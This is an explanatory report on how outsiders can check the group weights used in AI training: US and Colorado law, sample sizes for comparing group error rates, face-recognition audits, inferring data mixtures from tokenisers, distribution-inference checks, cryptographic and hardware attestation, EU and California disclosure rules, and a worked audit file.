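In April 2025, President Trump signed *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, an order directing federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. These steps make federal agencies less likely to pursue companies over unequal results. But a president can't repeal a statute, so workers can still sue employers for disparate impact under the law Congress passed in 1991.

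As Cooper and colleagues explain, a separate order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it criticised Colorado's by name. It also directed the Commerce Department to publish a list of burdensome state laws by 11 March 2026, but the department had not done so by late April. The order doesn't cancel any state law by itself. The government needs a court ruling or an act of Congress to do that, and attempts to pass an act had failed by late April.

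On 14 May 2026, before Colorado's 2024 AI law took effect, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The federal government had said that this duty would compel companies to calibrate by race and sex.

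Companies must still disclose information and keep records. They no longer have to complete annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

Enforcement will probably start later than January. On 27 April, the court barred the attorney general from acting on violations of the old law, or of any replacement passed in the same session, until 14 days after it rules on a request from xAI for an injunction. Violations before that point are permanently exempt. xAI has 28 days to make the request after Colorado adopts detailed rules, and the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse showed no request by mid-November 2026. Cooper and colleagues describe the underlying agreement as protecting xAI, but the wording of the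 court's order is not limited to one company. The judge has not ruled on whether a state can hold developers responsible for unequal results without forcing them to discriminate.

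## How outsiders can check the weights and their effects

Whether the law requires group weights, forbids them or leaves them to the developer, it has little effect unless somebody can find out what the developer did. A regulator, a customer or a researcher may want to check three things:

- the stated policy, which is what the developer says about how much each group should count;
- the mixture used, meaning the examples and loss weights that went into training and so set each group's effective share;
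- the group errors of the finished model.

Knowing a developer's stated policy, the actual training mixture or the model's errors is not enough to infer the other two. A developer can sincerely announce equal shares but fail to achieve them because a filter removed more of one group's text. A stated policy can also conflict with the developer's own figures, as happened with Salamandra's English text. Outsiders also can't infer the errors from the mixture, since on some tasks a group's share of the training data hardly affects the model's accuracy for that group.

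Equal error rates do not show that two groups had equal weights. Model 3 has an error of 8% on both groups, but training would choose it from the four models only if B had more than two thirds of the effective share. A higher error rate on B also does not prove that B was neglected, because B may be harder to predict, or have worse labels or blurrier photographs. Model 2 errs more often on B than on A, and training would choose it even if B had half of the effective share.

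### How many test cases a comparison needs

Group errors are the easiest of the three to check, because an auditor needs only access to the model and a set of cases with known answers and known groups. The number of cases depends on the size of the gap the auditor wants to detect. If the model's true accuracy is p on one group and q on the other:

cases per group ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²

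The 1.96 sets the chance of reporting a gap that doesn't exist at 5% (the significance level). The 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a gap of this size, if it exists, at 80% (the power). For accuracies of 90% and 88%, the auditor needs 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1056) ÷ 0.0004, or about 3,800 cases per group.

| True accuracy on the two groups | Test cases needed per group |
|---|---|
| 95% and 85% (model 1) | 140 |
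| 94% and 91% (model 2) | 1,200 |
| 90% and 88% | 3,800 |
| 90% and 89% | 14,700 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes nearly four times as many cases. A small test can therefore expose a system that fails one group badly, but a finding of "no significant difference" is very weak evidence that the system serves both groups equally well. If a model is right 90% of the time on group A, an auditor with 200 cases from group B would more likely than not miss a gap of less than about five percentage points, however many cases came from group A.

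An auditor who samples users at random needs many cases to test a small group. If 90% of users belong to group A and 10% to group B, the auditor needs about 22,700 cases to tell 90% accuracy on A from 88% on B. Drawing half the cases from each group reduces this to about 7,700.

Testing many groups creates false alarms. If a model is equally accurate for everyone and an auditor makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one apparent gap is 64%. Dividing the 5% by 20 brings that chance down to about 5%, but the auditor then needs about 7,300 cases per group instead of 3,800.

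Checking whether new weights helped a group can take far fewer cases, because the auditor can run the old and new models on the same ones. Only cases where exactly one model is right affect the comparison. If the new model corrects the old one on 3% of group B's cases and makes new mistakes on 1%, about 780 cases are enough to detect the two-point improvement.

### Gender Shades and its follow-up

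The 2018 audit that led face-recognition companies to collect more data was done entirely from outside the companies. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial systems that guess whether a face belongs to a man or a woman. Existing test sets were poorly suited to this because 79.6% of the people in one and 86.2% in another had lighter skin. So they assembled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and labelled them by skin type and sex.

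Microsoft's system was 93.7% accurate overall, but it misclassified 20.8% of the darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men. Testing by sex or skin type alone would have understated this gap, because the errors were concentrated among darker-skinned women.

After all three companies had released new versions, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added systems from Amazon and Kairos. The table shows error rates.

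| System | Lighter-skinned men, first audit | Darker-skinned women, first audit | Darker-skinned women, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | not tested | 22.5% |

Overall error at the three original companies also fell, by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, so accuracy for darker-skinned women improved without reducing overall accuracy on this test. Amazon and Kairos did much worse for darker-skinned women than Microsoft and Face++, which suggests that the companies audited earlier acted because of the publicity. The evidence is indirect, because nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos with this test before.

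Neither audit could show what had changed inside the systems. The companies may have added data from darker-skinned women, given that data more weight in the loss, or built better models, and the error rates would look the same. The test set also became less useful as the systems improved. It contains about 270 darker-skinned women, so Microsoft's remaining 1.5% error rate amounts to about four misclassified people. Because the photographs were known, a company could also tune its system to do well on them.

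### Face recognition in official tests

Face recognition proper compares two photographs and decides whether they show the same person. It produces a false negative when it fails to match two photographs of one person, and a false positive when it matches photographs of two different people. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) conducts the main official tests by running companies' algorithms on its own collections of photographs. For a 2019 study of demographic gaps, NIST used 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people.

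Gaps between groups were much larger for false positives than for false negatives, and appeared in many of the algorithms. False-positive rates for Asian and African American faces were often 10 to 100 times as high as for white faces. Some algorithms developed in Asia had no such gap between Asian and white faces. The mix of training photographs may therefore matter, but the study measured errors and did not examine training data.

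NIST continues to test new algorithms. Its *FRTE Demographics*, whose summary table dates from March 2025, reports that false-positive rates still vary by age, sex and region of birth even when the photographs are good. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that about three in every 100,000 comparisons of different people produce a false match. It then measures the rate separately for 50 groups, defined by five regions, five age bands and two sexes, comparing only people from the same group. The table gives the ratio between the worst and best groups' rates for each algorithm, so buyers can compare products.

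Measuring errors this rare requires very large tests. At a rate of three false matches per 100,000 comparisons, an auditor needs a million comparisons to expect 30 false matches. NIST can do this because it can compare each photograph with many others, but few outside auditors have suitable photograph collections.

NIST also explains why a gap in error rates between groups is weak evidence about training. Under-representation of a group in the training data is one possible cause of false positives. False negatives depend heavily on the photograph, and can rise for dark-skinned people when the lighting is too dim or for very tall people when nobody adjusts the camera. In those cases, a better camera would help more than a larger loss weight.

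Face recognition has become more accurate. NIST slides on the US developer Rank One Computing show lasting reductions in false rejections between 2017 and 2026, and include a warning about the risk of using old algorithms. But overall error can fall while the ratio of error rates between groups stays the same, and laboratory tests don't cover how police or shops use the systems. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the US after false matches, as of March 2026. It also reports that federal regulators banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition in its stores for five years, noting that false positives were more common in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities.

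### Reading language shares from a tokeniser

Outsiders can sometimes estimate a language model's data mixture from its tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. Companies often publish their tokenisers so that customers can work out what a query will cost. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that a tokeniser reveals a good deal about the text its developer built it from.

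Most tokenisers use byte-pair encoding. This method starts with single bytes, which for English are letters and punctuation marks, and counts how often each adjacent pair occurs in a large body of text. It merges the most frequent pair into a new token, counts again, and repeats this tens of thousands of times. The published list of merges therefore shows which pair was most frequent at each step. The 52nd merge in the tokeniser of OpenAI's GPT-4o joins a semicolon to a line break, which suggests that the text contained a lot of computer code.

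Suppose a tokeniser learned from a mixture of two languages, A and B, and an outsider has sample text in both. In every 1,000 pairs, the samples contain:

| Pair | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| t + h | 30 | 5 |
| e + n | 10 | 25 |
| i + n | 20 | 5 |

The tokeniser merged "th" first and "en" second. If a is A's share of the text, "th" must have been at least as common as "en":

30a + 5(1 − a) ≥ 10a + 25(1 − a), so a ≥ 1/2

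And "en" must have been at least as common as "in":

10a + 25(1 − a) ≥ 20a + 5(1 − a), so a ≤ 2/3

Two merges are enough to place A's share between 50% and 67%, and a real tokeniser provides thousands of such conditions. Some conditions will conflict because the outsider's sample never matches the original text exactly, so Hayase and colleagues use a standard optimisation method to find the shares that violate them least.

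To test the method, the researchers trained 100 tokenisers on known mixtures for each setting. The table converts the method's average scores into a typical error for one category's share.

| Mixture | Typical error | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 languages | 0.015 points | 12 points |
| 112 languages | 0.014 points | 1.2 points |
| 5 kinds of English text, such as books and web pages | 1.3 points | 20 points |
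| 10 languages, with sample text from a different source | 1.7 points | 12 points |

The method is very accurate when the outsider's sample resembles the original text. When the tokenisers were trained on web pages and the samples came from Wikipedia, the error grew more than a hundredfold to 1.7 points, which is still small enough to tell a major language from a minor one. The method works less well for groups that write in the same language. Deas and colleagues found that African American English made up less than 0.1% of the documents in C4, and an error of over one point would be more than ten times that share.

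The method estimated 39% non-English text for GPT-4o's tokeniser, compared with 3% for GPT-3.5's. French was the most common non-English language for GPT-4o, at 2.9%, and Hindi made up 1.4%. The method estimated 47% non-English text for NeMo, a model from the French company Mistral. For the first two generations of Anthropic's Claude, it estimated 57.5% code, 38.8% English and 3.7% other languages.

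These figures describe the text used to build the tokeniser, which can differ greatly from the text used to train the model. Meta reported that just over 5% of Llama 3's training data was high-quality non-English text. Llama 3's tokeniser extends GPT-3.5's, and Hayase and colleagues estimate that 48.5% of the text used to build the extension was non-English. Books made up an estimated 23.1% of the text for the first Llama tokeniser but a reported 4.5% of the model's training data. Developers have good reason to treat the two differently, and Tilde and the Barcelona centre both gave small languages extra weight when building their tokenisers. An outsider who inferred the models' language shares from those tokenisers would overestimate the shares of small languages.

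The method also can't detect loss weights or repetition during the model's own training. It requires the full merge list, which companies can withhold. Anthropic published the tokeniser for Claude 1 and 2 but not for Claude 3.

### Inferring group shares from the finished model

Outsiders can't use a tokeniser to check a medical classifier, but the classifier itself may carry traces of each group's share of its training data. Researchers call the search for these traces property inference or distribution inference, and first studied it as a threat to privacy. *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks* (2021) gives the example of inferring the proportion of women in a smile detector's training data.

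An outsider usually tries to distinguish two possibilities, for instance whether women made up 20% or 50% of the training data. *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning* (2025) describes a special case in which the lower figure is zero, so the outsider is testing whether the group was in the data at all.

Duddu, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning*, turned the attack into an audit, in which the developer cooperates and hands over the model's parameters:

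1. The auditor gathers data from the same kind of population as the developer's.
2. The auditor trains many models on samples in which the group's share varies.
3. The auditor trains a second classifier to recognise, from the parameters in a model's first layer, whether the group had the required share.
4. The auditor applies this classifier to the developer's model.

Such a check can accept a model trained on the wrong share or reject one trained on the right share, and the auditor can reduce one error by allowing more of the other. The table gives the error rate when both errors are equally likely; guessing would give 50%. The census models predicted whether a person earns over $50,000, and the X-ray models estimated age from images of hands. The check allowed a margin of ten percentage points around the required share, except at 0% and 100%.

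| Required share | Women, census | White people, census | Women and girls, hand X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | not tested |
| 20% | 14% | 10% | 3% |
| 50% | 41% | 42% | 21% |
| 80% | 19% | 13% | 5% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | not tested |

The check works perfectly when a group is absent or makes up all of the data, but is close to guessing on census data when the shares are about even. A regulator could use it to catch a developer who left women out, but not to confirm a policy of equal shares. This fits the earlier finding that aggregate loss hardly changes over the middle range of shares, because the check can detect shares only through their effect on the model.

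A dishonest developer can also tamper with the model's parameters. For several of the required shares, small changes to the first layer made the check accept every X-ray model it should have rejected, and further training of the other layers restored the models' accuracy. When Duddu and colleagues also trained the check on tampered models, it rejected most of the tampered X-ray models, but it still accepted up to 35% of those trained on census data for some shares.

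An auditor without access to a model's parameters can use its predictions. The method in *Dissecting Distribution Inference* (2022) measures how closely those predictions resemble the predictions of models trained with each candidate share, and in most settings it beat the best methods that use parameters. Developers can defend against it simply by resampling the data before training, according to the same paper. If a developer repeats 100 examples from B until they match 900 from A, the model may look as if it had learned from equal numbers of people, so the auditor could at best recover B's effective share, not the number of different people behind it.

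### Proving group shares without showing the data

A developer can prove what went into the model, so that outsiders don't have to rely on traces. The simplest proof is to hand over the training data, but medical records are private and companies treat their data as a trade secret. Attestation lets a developer convince a verifier, such as a regulator or a customer, that a statement about the data is true without revealing the data.

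Duddu and colleagues built a cryptographic version that proves that the group's share of the dataset meets the requirement and that the model was trained on that same dataset. The second proof stops the developer from proving the share on one dataset and training on another.

The developer splits every number in the data into two parts that each look random on their own and sends each part to a different server. The servers exchange messages to count the group's share and train the model, without either having access to the original data. The verifier combines their results. In principle, the method makes no errors, but it relies on the two servers not sharing what they hold.

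Counting the group's share required about 0.01 gigabytes of traffic. Training required between 229 and 1,438 gigabytes and took 18 to 35 minutes, for networks so small that ordinary training takes seconds. The method takes more than a hundred times as long as normal training, which makes it too slow for a large language model.

To save money, the auditor could try the cheaper check on the model's parameters first, and use cryptography only if a developer appeals against a rejection. This works well when the required share is very low or very high, but less well near the middle. For a requirement of about 50% women in the census data, with wrong acceptances held to 5%, the cheaper check would approve only 13% of the developers who met it, and the other 87% would need the cryptographic proof.

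Another cryptographic tool, the zero-knowledge proof, produces evidence that any number of verifiers can check, but it is slow. In *Laminator*, Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024) cite a system that took 72 seconds for a single training pass of a logistic regression, one of the simplest models, on 262,144 records with 1,024 attributes each.

*Laminator* instead uses processors with a protected area that even the computer's owner can't interfere with. The developer runs the counting and training programs there, and the chip signs a record of which program ran, on which data, with what result. The record identifies the program and the data by a hash, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. Any number of regulators and customers can check the same signature. Duddu and colleagues expect the overhead to be negligible for a developer who already trains inside such hardware.

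The signed record from hardware attestation can cover the training settings, including the loss formula, so it could prove a group's loss weight as well as its training share. None of the methods that work from outside can do this. But the verifier must trust the chip's manufacturer.

Attestation can't verify that the group labels are true. If a developer marks 400 of A's records as belonging to B, the chip will work as intended and still sign a false share. *Laminator* addresses this by adding certificates from parties that vouch for where the data came from, so the verifier has to trust those parties too.

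### What disclosure laws reveal

Attestation is voluntary, but two laws oblige developers to publish something about their training data. The EU's AI Act requires a public summary from every provider of a general-purpose AI model, a category that includes large language models and covers open models too. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain:

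- the amount of text, in one of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion;
- a description of the languages covered, with a focus on the EU's official ones;
- national, regional or demographic features of the data, if this information is readily available, relevant and practicable to report;
- the names of large public datasets;
- for text that the provider collected from the web, the top 10% of domain names by amount of content, with a shorter list for small companies.

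Under the notice, providers need not disclose the "exact mix and composition of data sources". A provider could list Latvian among its languages whether it made up 1% of the tokens or 0.001%. All three European models described earlier would probably fall in the same size range, since they were trained on roughly 2 to 10 trillion tokens.

Filters are also mostly exempt from disclosure. Providers must describe in general terms how they remove illegal content, but the template excludes data selection for other purposes, such as improving the model's abilities. Providers would not have to disclose a quality filter that discards far more of one group's text. For human feedback, they need only give a narrative description, without counting raters by group.

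One stated aim of the summary is to help companies that build on a model assess the diversity of its data. Without each language's share of the data, they can learn which languages are present but not whether there is enough text in any of them. The European Commission says the limits on disclosure are needed to protect trade secrets.

In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) report finding only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. The duty to publish them had applied to new models for five months, but the EU's AI Office could not yet enforce it. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

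California's AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026 to generative AI systems offered to the public. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists 12 topics for developers to disclose. They include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points (which can be given in general ranges), the types of data, and whether the developer cleaned or modified the data. None of the 12 topics covers the share of any group or language, or a loss weight.

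The question about cleaning could in theory expose a filter, because the developer must say why it cleaned the data. But a developer could answer that it removed low-quality text without saying whose text it was. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's disclosure groups the data for all its systems into broad categories, such as public material, partnerships, users and human trainers, and synthetic data.

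The general summaries that AB 2013 requires will not reveal anyone's weights, and xAI is challenging even this requirement in court. It argues that the law forces it to speak and to give away trade secrets. California replies that the summaries help people judge where a system's biases might come from. A federal judge refused to block the law in March 2026, and xAI appealed. According to Popular AI, the appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November.

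### A worked audit file

A developer who wants outsiders to be able to check a weighting policy would have to publish much more than these laws require. Suppose a company sells a diagnostic model to a hospital where 80% of patients belong to group A and 20% to group B. It promises that B counts for a quarter of the training, and that the error on each group stays below 10%. The file could look like this:

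| What the developer publishes | Entry | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the groups | How the hospital recorded membership, and how many patients have no record | Apply the same definition to other patients |
| Target population | 80% A, 20% B | Compare it with the hospital's own patients |
| Examples collected | 9,000 from A, 1,000 from B | Compare with the attested count |
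| Examples left after filtering | 8,100 from A, 600 from B | See that the filter kept 90% of A and 60% of B |
| Loss weights and repeats | A 1, B 4.5, no repeats | Calculate B's effective share |
| Errors on 4,000 new cases per group | A 6.0% (± 0.7), B 9.0% (± 0.9) | Repeat the test on other cases |
| Errors of the same model trained without loss weights | A 5%, B 15% | Calculate the accuracy cost |
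| Signed record of the training | Hashes of the data, program, settings and model | Confirm that these data and weights produced this model |

The outsider can now test the promise about training. With a weight of 4.5, B's 600 examples count as much as 2,700, so B's share is 2,700 ÷ (2,700 + 8,100), or exactly 25%. The outsider would have calculated 33% without the row on filtering, by starting from 1,000 examples, and 6.9% without the row on weights.

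The promise about errors also holds, though narrowly. With 4,000 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the error on B is 8.1% to 9.9%. With 2,500 cases, the upper limit would have been 10.1%, and the same 9% error would not have confirmed the promise. For a medical model, the developer should also report missed cases and false alarms separately, since overall error can hide a rise in missed cases.

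The comparison model shows how the policy affects accuracy. At 80/20 shares, the aggregate error is 6.6% with the weights and 7.0% without, so the policy makes the model more accurate for this hospital. A hospital where only 10% of patients belong to B can calculate from the same figures that the weights would raise its aggregate error by 0.3 points. The developer has to train the comparison model with equal care, since a badly trained one would make the weights look better than they are.

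Evidence that the audited party chooses can mislead even when every figure in it is correct. An independent laboratory should therefore pick the test cases and keep them secret until the developer has finalized the model. In the EU, a developer who used ethnicity data under Article 4a can't pass those data to the laboratory, so the laboratory would have to recruit its own patients. The signed record covers the counts and weights in the file, which no test of the finished model can confirm.

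For a language model, the file would list each language's tokens before and after filtering, the number of passes through its text, and any change in the mixture during training. It would also give the number of comparisons each group of raters supplied. Tilde has published part of this for TildeOpen.
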